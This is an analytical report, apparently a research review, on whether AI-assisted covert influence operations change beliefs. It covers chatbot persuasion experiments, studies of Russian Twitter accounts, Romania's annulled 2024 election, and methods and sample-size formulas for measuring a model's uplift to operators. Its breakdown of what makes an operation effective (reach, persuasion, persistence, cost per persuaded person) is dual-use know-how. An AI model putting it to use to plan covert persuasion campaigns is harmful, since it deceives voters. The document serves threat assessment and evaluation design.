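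Differences in the length of exposure could make a real operation more or less persuasive than the experiments suggest. A resident may glance at a headline for two seconds, far less than the experiments required, or may chat with the fisherman persona every week for three months. None of these experiments tests a persona that talks to the same person for weeks, so we don't know whether the effect of repeated conversations would accumulate or people would just tire of them.

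Most of the effects were measured by a survey minutes after the argument ended. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained one month after participants talked to GPT-4o. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people gave their opinions again after a median of ten months. The effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of talking to a person from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

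The persuasive effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If it shrank by about 60% every month, almost none would be left after ten months, but about 14% remained. The two studies used different models and prompts, and the 1.9-point estimate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.3, so exactly how the effect fades is uncertain. For a vote three months away, a reasonable guess is that the port firm would keep between a seventh and two fifths of its initial gain.

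### Evidence from real campaigns

Field experiments on election campaigns change most of these conditions at once. Campaigns contact a randomly chosen group of voters, nobody pays the voters to listen, and the opposing campaign continues its work as usual. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found an average effect of zero on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. They then ran nine experiments of their own, and the average effect was also zero.

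According to Mother Jones, advertising a few months before an election appeared to have an effect, but it had worn off by Election Day. This resembles the decay in the chatbot studies. An experiment that measured opinion only in the summer would have shown the effect but missed its decay.

Some people may be persuadable even when the average effect is zero. Scholars Strategy Network's *What campaigns need to know* (2017) describes how the group Working America used early field experiments to find voters who responded to its canvassers. In one state, this approach gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and past experience would have. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite field experiments in which long conversations with canvassers durably changed attitudes.

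The review by Kalla and Broockman is a reason for caution in applying the voter study by Lin and colleagues to a real election, but it is less relevant to the port referendum. In American general elections, most voters form an opinion of a candidate from the party label before any campaign contacts them. If the country's parties haven't taken sides on the lease, residents may be easier to persuade, as participants in the policy experiments were. The review also covers campaigns run by people, so it doesn't rule out an effect from a much more persuasive conversation. The commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* puts the realistic effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, which can still decide a close race.

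### Could operators bring conversation to scale?

The best argument that the laboratory results will transfer starts with the fact that, unlike automated scores, they were measured on real people, including many who initially disagreed. In the 2026 study, 48% of participants who initially opposed the position supported it after talking to AI. An effect still detectable after ten months is also hard to explain as inattention or a wish to please the researchers. Rand told Scientific American that the findings contradict the usual view that people's minds are exceedingly difficult to change about politics.

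Long personal conversations used to be rare because each one needed a paid human. A model can hold thousands at once, and the port firm could use one to speak for each of its 300 invented residents. Even if only a small share of people answer, the firm could contact far more people than canvassers could. These experiments don't measure the cost per person persuaded, which determines whether the effort would be worth the money.

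The firm would also need residents to reply, and there is little sign so far that operators have built their work around conversation. Private chats were a main product of only one of the 18 operations compared earlier from OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports, in which the operators impersonated an Iranian activist. The 686 automated accounts that Clemson researchers found on X did reply to real users, but replying to a political post is very different from holding a 14-minute conversation.

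Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that both covert operations and open political campaigns now use AI for two-way text conversations, so the practice may be growing. No source here gives a figure for how common it is. Outsiders can find public posts much more easily than private messages, so operations that rely on conversation may be under-represented among documented cases.

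## Field evidence on whether influence operations change beliefs

Researchers studying a real influence operation have to find out who saw its content, which they would control in a persuasion experiment, and whether those people would have changed their minds anyway. Very few studies have managed both, and the two best are about Russian Twitter accounts from before operators had useful language models.

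### Why belief change is hard to observe

Suppose 1,000 residents of the port country read the firm's articles, and 70% of them oppose the lease, compared with 50% of everyone else. The articles may have persuaded 200 people, or they may have changed nobody's mind and attracted more readers who already opposed the lease. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

A survey taken before the articles appeared would help, but operators work in secret, so researchers rarely know when to run one. In both Twitter studies, the surveys happened to take place before Twitter published its lists of Russian accounts.

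Even then, the views of readers and non-readers may have been diverging for other reasons. A resident who follows many angry local pages may see the firm's articles and also hear more about the dock strike. Random assignment would solve this problem, but researchers would have to send covert propaganda to unsuspecting people.

Researchers can sometimes use an accident of timing to study influence operations. *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* relies on Russian operators taking days off for reasons unrelated to American voters. Its main weakness is that betting odds reflect gamblers' expectations rather than voters' beliefs.

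### Russian accounts in the 2016 US election

*Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) followed 1,496 Americans through the 2016 presidential campaign. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April and again in late October, then asked after the election how they had voted. Participants had shared their Twitter account names, so the researchers could collect eight months of posts, about 1.2 billion, from the accounts participants followed. The researchers used Twitter's lists to identify posts from the Internet Research Agency and from smaller foreign campaigns.

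The participants' timelines contained 786,634 posts from foreign campaigns, 86% of them Russian. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American Twitter users, or 63% of roughly 51 million, could have seen at least one Russian post.

But most of those people could have seen very few. About 15 participants (1% of the sample) accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian posts, and about 150 (10%) accounted for 98%. During the last month of the campaign, the average participant had about four Russian posts a day in their timeline, and the median participant had none. The daily averages for posts from national news organisations and politicians were 106 and 35.

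Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats or independents. An operation meant to help Donald Trump therefore mostly reached people who probably already supported him. Most of the posts came through retweets by ordinary accounts, so few participants had chosen to follow a Russian account. But participants had chosen which ordinary accounts to follow, so their exposure was far from random.

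The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight issues, their ideology, or how far apart they thought the candidates were. They also compared the votes their model predicted at the actual level of exposure with the votes it predicted if nobody had seen a Russian post. Exposure was associated with a fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78.

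The result is an average across all participants, most of whom had little propaganda in their timelines. It does not measure the effect on people who see a lot of propaganda and don't already agree with it. The sample can't reveal much about that effect, because it included only about 15 heavily exposed people, mostly strong Republicans. Twitter's data also show which posts were in a user's timeline but not which ones the user read.

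### What the null result rules out

A statistically insignificant result can mean that there was no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. To distinguish these possibilities, Eady and colleagues used equivalence tests, which show how large an effect the data can exclude. For all but one of 18 attitude measures, they excluded a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations. For example, if changes on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the test would exclude an effect of 6 points but not one of 3.

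The vote estimate needs similar care because its interval applies only to Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. Trump would have lost the election if Hillary Clinton had won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. His largest margin there was 0.77 points, in Wisconsin, which is almost the same as the top of the interval, 0.78%. If that share of users had switched from Clinton to Trump, the gap would have moved by 1.56 points among users and by about 0.33 points in the whole electorate. That is more than Trump's margin in Michigan, about 0.2 points, but less than half of his margin in Wisconsin, so he would still have won the election without those switches. This assumes that Twitter users voted at the same rate as other people and that these states resembled the rest of the country.

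The study is therefore good evidence that the Twitter posts did not decide the election by directly changing their readers' votes. It is not conclusive, because exposed and unexposed people may have differed in ways that hid an effect. It also leaves out Facebook, images and videos, and the hacking of political opponents, any of which could have mattered more.

### Contact with Russian accounts in 2017

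Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, measured users' interactions with Russian accounts rather than everything in their timelines. Interactions could be direct, such as liking or retweeting an account's post, or indirect, such as following the account or having a friend who mentioned it. They used surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week.

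About 19% of participants had interacted with one of these accounts. The strongest predictor of interaction was the share of political accounts they followed that were on their own side, then their interest in politics. As in 2016, the people in contact with the operation seem to have been among the hardest to persuade. Even for them, Russian accounts made up only about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

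The researchers measured six outcomes. Two concerned feelings about the other party, including whether the participant would be unhappy if a relative married one of its members. Two concerned ideology, and two concerned which political accounts participants followed. Interaction was not significantly associated with any of them.

However, after leaving out people who had interacted before the first survey, the researchers had only 44 people with new contact to compare with 1,106 without. In a simple comparison of groups this size, the standard error is √(1/44 + 1/1,106), or about 0.15 standard deviations, so the study would miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, an effect of that size is 7.5 points, as large as many of the effects in the chatbot experiments.

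A second comparison, covering February 2016 to April 2018, included 213 people who had contact with the Russian accounts and 1,017 who did not. It could detect effects about half as large as the first comparison could, and it also detected none, even among people with three or more interactions. But the only outcome available was a five-point question about ideology, and people rarely change their answer to it. Bail and colleagues also note that Twitter had already suspended many Russian accounts in 2017, which cut the number active each day from about 300 to 100.

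Some evidence points in the other direction. A working paper described in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* found that people changed how often they tweeted, and in what tone, after automated Russian accounts contacted them. The working paper presents this as a correlation, and a change in tone is not necessarily a change in belief.

Together, the two main studies make large direct effects on American Twitter users unlikely. They are weaker evidence about the port referendum, where residents have no party label to guide them and fewer competing news stories to read.

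### The missing study of an AI-assisted operation

No published study appears to have measured people's beliefs before and after they encountered an AI-assisted operation outside an experiment. The closest is the DC Weekly study by Wack and colleagues, which measured the site's output and tested its articles on recruited participants but did not follow the site's own readers.

Repeating the 2016 study would also be harder now. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, Jackson notes that researchers could get data more cheaply and easily when X was still Twitter. So the Clemson team counted posts instead of collecting them all. They studied 11 invented stories about corruption by President Zelenskyy that a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 planted between 2023 and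 2025.

The stories contained words that people had rarely used when writing about Zelenskyy, such as "Cartier" or "yacht", so the researchers could measure the share of posts about him that included each word before and after its story appeared. In the week after a story appeared, about 8% of X posts about Zelenskyy concerned it, on average.

This design has the before-and-after measurement that most field research lacks, and the effect is large. But the count presumably includes posts that mocked or debunked the story and posts by the campaign's own paid influencers. The 11 stories were also unusually well documented, so they probably spread further than the campaign's typical story. Linvill argues that the operators want to change what people talk about rather than what they believe, and that politicians may mistake the conversation for public opinion. The data are consistent with the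 first claim, but the 8% figure doesn't test whether politicians make that mistake.

Observatories often rely on similar indicators. *The impact of Kremlin disinformation* (2024), from a European research centre on hybrid threats, discusses the repetition of a narrative as a sign of success. Repetition can show that an idea has spread, but people also repeat claims they reject.

CREST, a British security research centre, proposes distinguishing between an operation's effort, exposure and effect. It concludes that no adequate method exists for estimating the effects of foreign operations on the UK, and calls the usual reach and engagement figures "highly limited and likely misleading". These problems affect both optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

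### Are the fears overstated?

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. For AI-generated misinformation to matter, someone has to produce it, people have to see it, and it has to persuade them. They consider getting people to see it the main bottleneck, because voters have limited attention and mostly turn to a few sources they trust. People who want misinformation can already find plenty of it, so producing more may not increase how much they consume.

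In one experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable American voters an average of 754 political adverts each over eight months. The effect on turnout was small but distinguishable from zero. This is unusually strong evidence because the researchers controlled who saw the adverts. But the adverts were open campaigning, and a covert operation may be more credible because its readers don't know who is behind it.

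Simon and Altay argued in mid-2025 that language models were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. That argument is weaker now that models have outperformed elite debaters in live conversation, but their argument about attention still holds. They concede that AI content could have a stronger effect where little other information circulates, although they doubt it would outperform other content even there. A vote on a port lease in a small country might be such a case.

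Political scientist Jacob Shapiro reaches a similar view in a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025). He finds little direct evidence that influence operations work, and says that direct exposure in the United States is tiny, so any effect would have to occur indirectly. He says small, short-term effects are possible on less prominent issues. His definition covers campaigns by states and ruling parties, so it would exclude a commercial operation like the port firm's.

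Data from India also suggest that AI content was less common than many people feared. According to a summary of Chauchard and Garimella (2026), *The hype versus the reality of generative AI in elections*, about 1.1% of the images in WhatsApp data that people in Uttar Pradesh donated around the 2024 election were AI-generated. Most of these were harmless, such as greetings and religious pictures. The estimate is a lower bound and excludes text, which is harder to recognise as AI-generated.

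The US midterms of November 2026 are a more recent test. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that Republicans bought about 90% of at least $187 million in AI-generated adverts, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates most targeted by deepfakes, won his Senate race in Texas.

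These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they don't rule out a moderate one. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and the adverts could have gained Republicans a point while other factors lost them five. Talarico might also have won by more without the deepfakes.

Tadepalli's most useful evidence comes from a campaign that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7% of the voters it contacted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about 2 or 3 in every 1,000 voters contacted. The conversations in the experiments lasted 9 to 14 minutes, so more people may have talked for long enough to be persuaded. Still, the reply rate supports the view that getting voters' attention is a bigger obstacle than making a good argument.

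DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. The evidence on production is much stronger. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025), in *Cheap Tricks*, found that AI had made campaigns faster and larger. Operators may therefore benefit from AI even though the evidence of persuasion is weak.

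### Reasons for greater concern

Some effects would be too small for these studies to detect but large enough to matter. Suppose 200,000 people vote in the port referendum and the lease wins by 50.2% to 49.8%. The margin is 800 votes, so the firm would have needed only 401 people to switch sides, or about 0.2% of voters. The interval in the 2016 Twitter study extended almost a point on each side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.2 points would take about 35,000 participants instead of 1,496, but a larger sample would not correct for non-random exposure.

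An operation can also influence a few powerful people without moving the public. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the network's fake stories. If such a story changed a decision about aid to Ukraine, a survey of ordinary voters would not detect the effect. But that effect is hard to establish, because a politician may repeat a story that supports a position they already hold.

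Chatbots may also make false stories more credible. In October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video accused Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who would ignore an unknown account might believe an assistant they use every day, but nobody has published evidence on how many voters saw these answers or believed them.

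Harassment doesn't depend on persuasion. An operation can frighten a dissident into silence or get someone arrested without changing average opinion. Neither Twitter study measured effects like these. Shapiro also notes that researchers have hardly studied operations in conflict settings, such as the one in the Central African Republic, where a false accusation can be most dangerous.

People on both sides of the debate worry about loss of trust. Eady and colleagues suggest that the largest effect of Russia's Twitter campaign may have been to convince Americans that it had worked. Simon and Altay similarly warn that alarm about AI could reduce trust in democracy. If both are right, exaggerating an operation's success can help its operators by reducing trust.

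Finally, effects might build up slowly. CREST distinguishes acute effects, which follow a particular event, from chronic ones, which accumulate over repeated campaigns and are especially hard to measure. How much they accumulate depends on how quickly people return to their earlier views. If an operation moved opinion by 1 point every month and 60% of any existing change faded each month, the total would never exceed about 1.7 points (1 / 0.6). But in the chatbot experiments, some of the effect remained after ten months. If 0.1 points of each month's change were permanent, a ten-year operation would add another 12 points.

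That calculation assumes that every month's material works as well as the first month's, which seems unlikely. The eight-month advertising experiment found that heavy repetition had little effect. But no study has followed the targets of a covert operation for years, so a cumulative effect remains possible.

### Romania's annulled presidential vote

Romania's 2024 presidential election is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that influence operations achieve little. Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate who campaigned almost entirely on social media, won the first round on 24 November with 23% of the vote. He finished four points ahead of Elena Lasconi, according to GZERO Media's *In historic first, an EU country annuls an election*. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court annulled the result.

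The evidence is much better on some questions than on others.

| Question | State of the evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Did accounts coordinate to promote Georgescu? | Preliminary evidence of a network that generated fake engagement on TikTok, allegedly with 25,000 accounts |
| Did anyone pay for hidden promotion? | At least one undisclosed influencer campaign, allegedly worth €380,000 in total |
| Did the content reach voters? | His videos spread widely, but it is unclear how many views the network caused |
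| Did Russia pay for it or direct it? | Suspected by the intelligence services, but unproven by May 2025 |
| Did it change votes? | No published estimate found |

*The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, reports that the coordinated accounts triggered TikTok's search recommendations and that influencers promoted an unnamed ideal candidate without disclosing that it was a campaign. It also reports that supporters used the gifts viewers can send during livestreams to amplify political content. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* adds that, by the government's own account, the paid influencers did not know which candidate they were helping.

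The case for Russian involvement is weaker. *Step by Step Through Călin Georgescu's TikTok Campaign Playbook* (Šlerka, 2025) reports that the court relied on intelligence documents that suggested foreign financing and alluded to Russian influence, which nobody had yet proved. Prosecutors had formally accused Georgescu's main backer of buying votes. If the accusation is true, some of Georgescu's support came from cash and not from TikTok.

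Critics of the annulment point to the small sums involved. ZNetwork's *Romanians told to vote better* compares the alleged €380,000 with the €11 million that a rival, Marcel Ciolacu, spent on his campaign. This comparison has limited value, because a recommendation system can spread a cheap video further than an expensive advert. The article's stronger point is that a viral message still has to persuade people.

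To estimate the effect on votes, researchers would need to know how much support Georgescu gained from TikTok and how much of his visibility there came from the coordinated accounts. In a hypothetical case, TikTok gave him 10 of his 23 percentage points. If the network caused a tenth of that gain, it added 1 point, and he would have finished ahead of Lasconi without it. If it caused 80%, it added 8 points and probably put him in the runoff. The evidence of coordination is consistent with either case.

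A large effect is more plausible in the Romanian case than in the American studies. Most American voters already knew Trump and Clinton, whereas many Romanians may have first heard of Georgescu on TikTok, and people are unlikely to vote for a candidate they have never heard of. But his message may also have appealed to many voters, and real supporters may have shared his videos.

TikTok's records could help answer the first question, especially if researchers linked them to surveys of the same users. EU regulators have investigated how TikTok handles election risks, but the Digital Services Act sets no deadline for finishing these investigations, as Tech Policy Press' *TikTok, Telegram and Trust* points out. The records alone would not show how users would have voted without the videos.

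AI's role is also uncertain, since *The "Romanian Scenario" as a Security Risk* lists AI-driven manipulation only as a possible part of the operation. The paper also traces how the court's annulment of the election became a "stolen election" story that could damage trust in institutions across Europe. Because the annulment was a response to the operation and helped create that story, the story's effect on trust can't be attributed to the TikTok videos alone.

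## How to measure the uplift a model gives an operation

Even a perfect field study of the port referendum would show only what the firm's campaign achieved. To judge a model's contribution, we also need to know what the firm would have achieved without it. Uplift is the difference between the two, provided the firm has the same money and time in both cases:

uplift = result with the model − result with the best alternative

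The best alternative might be freelance writers, a model that anyone can download, or more advertising. Uplift can be negative, for example if the firm spends its budget on chatbots when adverts would have worked better.

The budgets have to be equal because an operator can spend savings elsewhere. By the earlier estimate, the port firm saves about $6,000 if a model writes its 400 articles. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, put the price of American political video adverts in the 2024 election at about $50 per 1,000 views. At that price, $6,000 buys about 120,000 views, and a test that compared only the articles would miss them. The size of this effect depends on how much of the budget goes to content. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated that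 a highly reliable model could cut the cost of generating content by up to 70%. If content takes a tenth of the firm's budget, that frees at most 7% of the total.

Developers and researchers also use "uplift" for other comparisons. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI as uplift, while OpenAI has used the word for changes between model versions. Anthropic defines it as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". In the IO Factory simulation, Olejnik and colleagues compared a campaign with no campaign, so their "directional lift" isn't uplift in any of these senses.

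The right comparison depends on what the measurement is for. A government that wants to know how AI has changed influence operations should compare operators who have AI with operators who don't. A developer deciding whether to release a new model should compare it with the tools operators can already get, including other companies' models.

But the developer's comparison can hide a large cumulative uplift. If each of ten successive models makes operations 10% more effective than the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small uplift, even though the ten together make operations 2.6 times as effective. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who run uplift studies, one of whom called this a "boiling frog" problem. Reporting both comparisons would avoid it.

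### Reach, persuasion and persistence

A simple model of an operation's result is:

B = E × p × k

B is the number of people whose view is still different on voting day because of the operation. E is the number of people exposed, p is the average change in belief per person, and k is the share of that change that lasts.

Suppose an operation in a large country reaches 10,000 people, moves their views by 2 percentage points on average, and a third of the change lasts.

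| Change to the operation | Calculation | People still persuaded | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 × 0.02 × 1/3 | 67 | |
| Twice as persuasive | 10,000 × 0.04 × 1/3 | 133 | 67 |
| Twice the reach | 20,000 × 0.02 × 1/3 | 133 | 67 |
| All of the change lasts | 10,000 × 0.02 × 1 | 200 | 133 |
| Reaches a million people | 1,000,000 × 0.02 × 1/3 | 6,667 | 6,600 |

The last row has the largest gain because it multiplies reach by 100, while the second row only doubles persuasion. This doesn't prove that reach matters more, since the same proportional increase in either factor would produce the same gain. We therefore need to know which factor a model can change and by how much.

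In this example, k can at most triple. Persuasion could increase more, but AI's measured advantage over skilled people is modest. In live conversation, models were about 1.6 times as persuasive as elite debaters. Reach varies most between operations, but the Fish Food tweets suggest that it depends mainly on how many followers an account already has, so a model may have little influence on it.

Small gains also multiply. A model that raised all three factors by 50% would more than triple the result.

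To calculate uplift, a researcher works out B with the new model and without it, then subtracts. Suppose the operation above used freelancers and persuaded 67 people. With the new model, the operation's messages move opinion by 3 points and the money saved lets it reach 12,000 people, so it persuades 120. The uplift over freelancers is 53 people. But if the operation could have used a downloaded model to reach 11,500 people and move them by 2.8 points, it could have persuaded 107 without the new model, whose uplift is then only 13 people.

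One way this formula can go wrong is that people reached later may differ from people reached first. If the first 10,000 were members of groups that care about the issue, p might fall from 2 points to 0.2 across a million people, and the operation would persuade about 670 people instead of 6,667. The formula can also underestimate the effect. Russian posts in 2016 mostly reached strong Republicans, so a wider audience might have included more people whom the posts could still persuade.

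The formula also leaves out what people do after they see a message. A minister who repeats a false claim can bring it to a much larger second audience, with its own values of E, p and k. The talk summarised by CREST pointed to indirect routes like this.

If an operator isn't trying to change beliefs, the definition of uplift still applies, but B has to measure something else. For the cloned account of the Iranian activist, B could be the number of contacts who answered the impostor or revealed something dangerous.

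### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It introduces these terms in its account of cyberattacks, but its influence cases also contain evidence of scale and depth. For scale, it reports that Russian state media staff produced far more with Claude than they could have unaided. For depth, the operators who impersonated the activist used about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

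These mostly measure work done. Speed raises B if publishing first brings in more readers, and scale raises it if the extra posts reach new people. Depth could raise p by making messages more personal, although personalisation added little in the largest experiment on it. Depth may matter more when the operator wants to harm a particular person, because a detailed profile could be dangerous even if it persuades nobody.

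Anthropic also has no comparison group. Its claim that an Iranian institution would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office to produce its plans and manuals is an investigator's estimate. The work probably would have taken many people, but the institution might have hired them, used another model, or skipped some of the manuals with little effect on the operation.

Such case evidence is still useful for spotting operations that would not otherwise exist. If the person behind the Bangladeshi operation could not have afforded writers and had no other usable model, the operation would not have existed without the model it used, and the uplift is everything the operation achieved. An experiment that gives every team a budget and tells it to run a campaign would not measure this kind of uplift.

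### Six possible designs

No single study can measure every part of the formula well. The table compares six designs, with rough judgements of their cost.

| Design | What it would reveal | Cost | Main weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial of operator teams in a closed setting | Uplift at several steps of a campaign | High, because each team needs weeks of pay | Few teams, stand-ins for real operators, artificial audience |
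| Cost per persuaded person | Whether a model beats other uses of the same money | Moderate | Relies on guesses about effects outside a survey |
| Tasks sampled from takedown cases | Time and money saved on work that operators really request | Low | Covers only operations that companies caught and chose to publish |
| Tests of the steps that limit real operations | Whether a model helps with reach, such as placing articles | Moderate | Success at one step may not carry through to the next |
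| Volunteer panel with a realistic feed | Whether people notice, believe and remember the content | High | Volunteers know they are in a study |
| Past scores checked against later operations | Whether laboratory scores predict anything | Low, but takes years | Few comparable operations |

### Trials of operator teams

For the port case, researchers could hire 40 teams of marketing freelancers and give each the same budget and two weeks. The teams would campaign about an invented local dispute on a closed platform whose users had agreed to take part. Half the teams, chosen at random, would get the new model, and the other half could use anything else on the market, including downloaded models.

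Nobody appears to have published a trial like this for influence operations, but researchers have run comparable trials for other kinds of misuse. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial for the UK's AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI tools. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a much larger study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tasks. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable red teams (groups that play the attacker).

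The most instructive precedent is a biology trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that model the steps of making a virus. Half could use the internet but not language models, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models did very well on written biology tests, but only 5.2% of the people who had them completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without them.

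The models may still have helped. With so few successes in either group, the true completion rate with models could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. But the trial shows that a model can score high on a test and still add little or nothing to the final result. Campaign execution scores raise the same worry. The trial also shows how strong an ordinary alternative can be, since both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

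The intermediate steps are worth measuring as well as the final outcome. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording success at several points and starting from an explicit description of the attacker, including skills and resources. In the port trial, researchers could record how many articles each team published, how many platform users opened them, how much those users' views changed and how much of the change remained a month later. If the model doubled the number of articles but not the number of readers, they would know where the gain stopped.

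Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described several practical problems, most of which would also affect this trial. Real attackers don't volunteer for research, so students or professionals must stand in for them. A marketing freelancer is a fairly good stand-in for the port firm's staff, but a poor one for a Russian intelligence officer. People who have never used AI may gain little from it in a two-week trial but much more after six months of practice. A developer may also update the model partway through, so that early and late participants use different tools.

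Keeping the comparison group away from the model is also difficult. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, points out that search engines now include AI and that participants can use public models at home. Hong and colleagues supplied laptops that blocked language models, and only 4 of the 76 people in the internet group reported using AI tools. The port trial would be easier to control if its comparison group could use existing models, because the researchers would only have to block access to the new one.

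A trial's results also apply only to the approaches it tested. If the model doesn't help teams that publish fake news sites, it might still help teams that talk to people privately.

### How many readers and how many teams

A trial has to be large enough to detect the effect it is looking for. Suppose half of the people in a comparison group oppose the lease, and researchers want to detect an increase to 52% among people who saw the campaign. The number of people needed in each group is:

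n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

Here a is 0.50 and b is 0.52. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size. The result is about 9,800 people per group. The stricter 0.5% level that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for new claims about AI would require about 16,600 per group.

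This calculation compares a campaign with no campaign. Uplift is harder to detect because it is the difference between the effects of two campaigns, both of which may work. If the freelancers' campaign raises opposition to 52% and the model's campaign raises it to 52.5%, detecting the half-point difference takes more than 150,000 people per group.

Better measurement can reduce the number of people needed. If people rate their agreement from 0 to 100 and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 2,450 people per group are enough to detect a 2-point shift. If they also answer before the campaign, and the two answers correlate at 0.8, about 880 per group are enough. But the port firm cares about votes, and a 2-point shift on a scale is not the same as 2% of people changing sides.

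Trials of teams have a further problem. Chance assigns the model to teams, so the team is the unit that counts. With 20 teams per group and 500 readers per team, each group has 10,000 readers, which looks like enough. But readers of the same team see the same campaign, and a talented team may persuade many of them whichever tools it has. Statisticians correct for this with a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

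Here m is the number of readers per team and ρ measures how similar outcomes are among readers of the same team. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is about 6, and the 10,000 readers provide only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones. The smallest difference the trial could reliably detect would then be about 5 points instead of 2. Adding more readers per team would barely help. To detect a 2-point difference, the researchers would need nearly 120 teams in each group.

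Few studies are that large. The median sample was 110 people across the 16 uplift studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. The obvious reasons are money and time. The biology trial would have taken almost 24,000 hours of participants' time if everyone had attended every session. Even the study with 527 red teams had only about 44 teams per condition in each of its four subject areas.

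A team trial is therefore better at detecting large differences in output, time or cost than small differences in belief. Researchers could use team trials to measure how much a model increases what teams publish and what people read, then test a sample of the resulting articles in a separate experiment with thousands of readers.

### The cost of persuading one person

Another approach is to measure the cost of changing one person's mind. This measure lets researchers compare chatbots, adverts and canvassers, and it includes the cost of getting people's attention, which most persuasion experiments leave out.

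In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 participants, comparing conversations with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet to videos of human persuaders, including real campaign adverts. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive. In the first experiment, both raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower university fees that local residents pay. The increase was about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later.

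The researchers then paid for adverts on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, or $3.68 each including computing costs. In a second round they offered people $1 to take part, and they also priced conversations on Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. In each case:

cost per persuaded person = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect per person

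| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot, unpaid users from Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, users offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| Video adverts | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

Chatbots look cheaper than video adverts almost entirely because of one assumption. People pay less attention to a real advert than to a video in a survey, so Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain. The median answer was 14% and the lowest was 1%. The researchers used 1% for adverts, because real campaigns often have tiny effects and experts tend to be overconfident, but applied no discount to chatbots.

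With the median answer instead, adverts would have a lasting effect of 0.7 points and cost about $7 per persuaded person. Their estimated cost per persuaded person is $1 divided by the share of the survey effect that lasts, so adverts cost less than every chatbot method if more than about 2% of the effect lasts.

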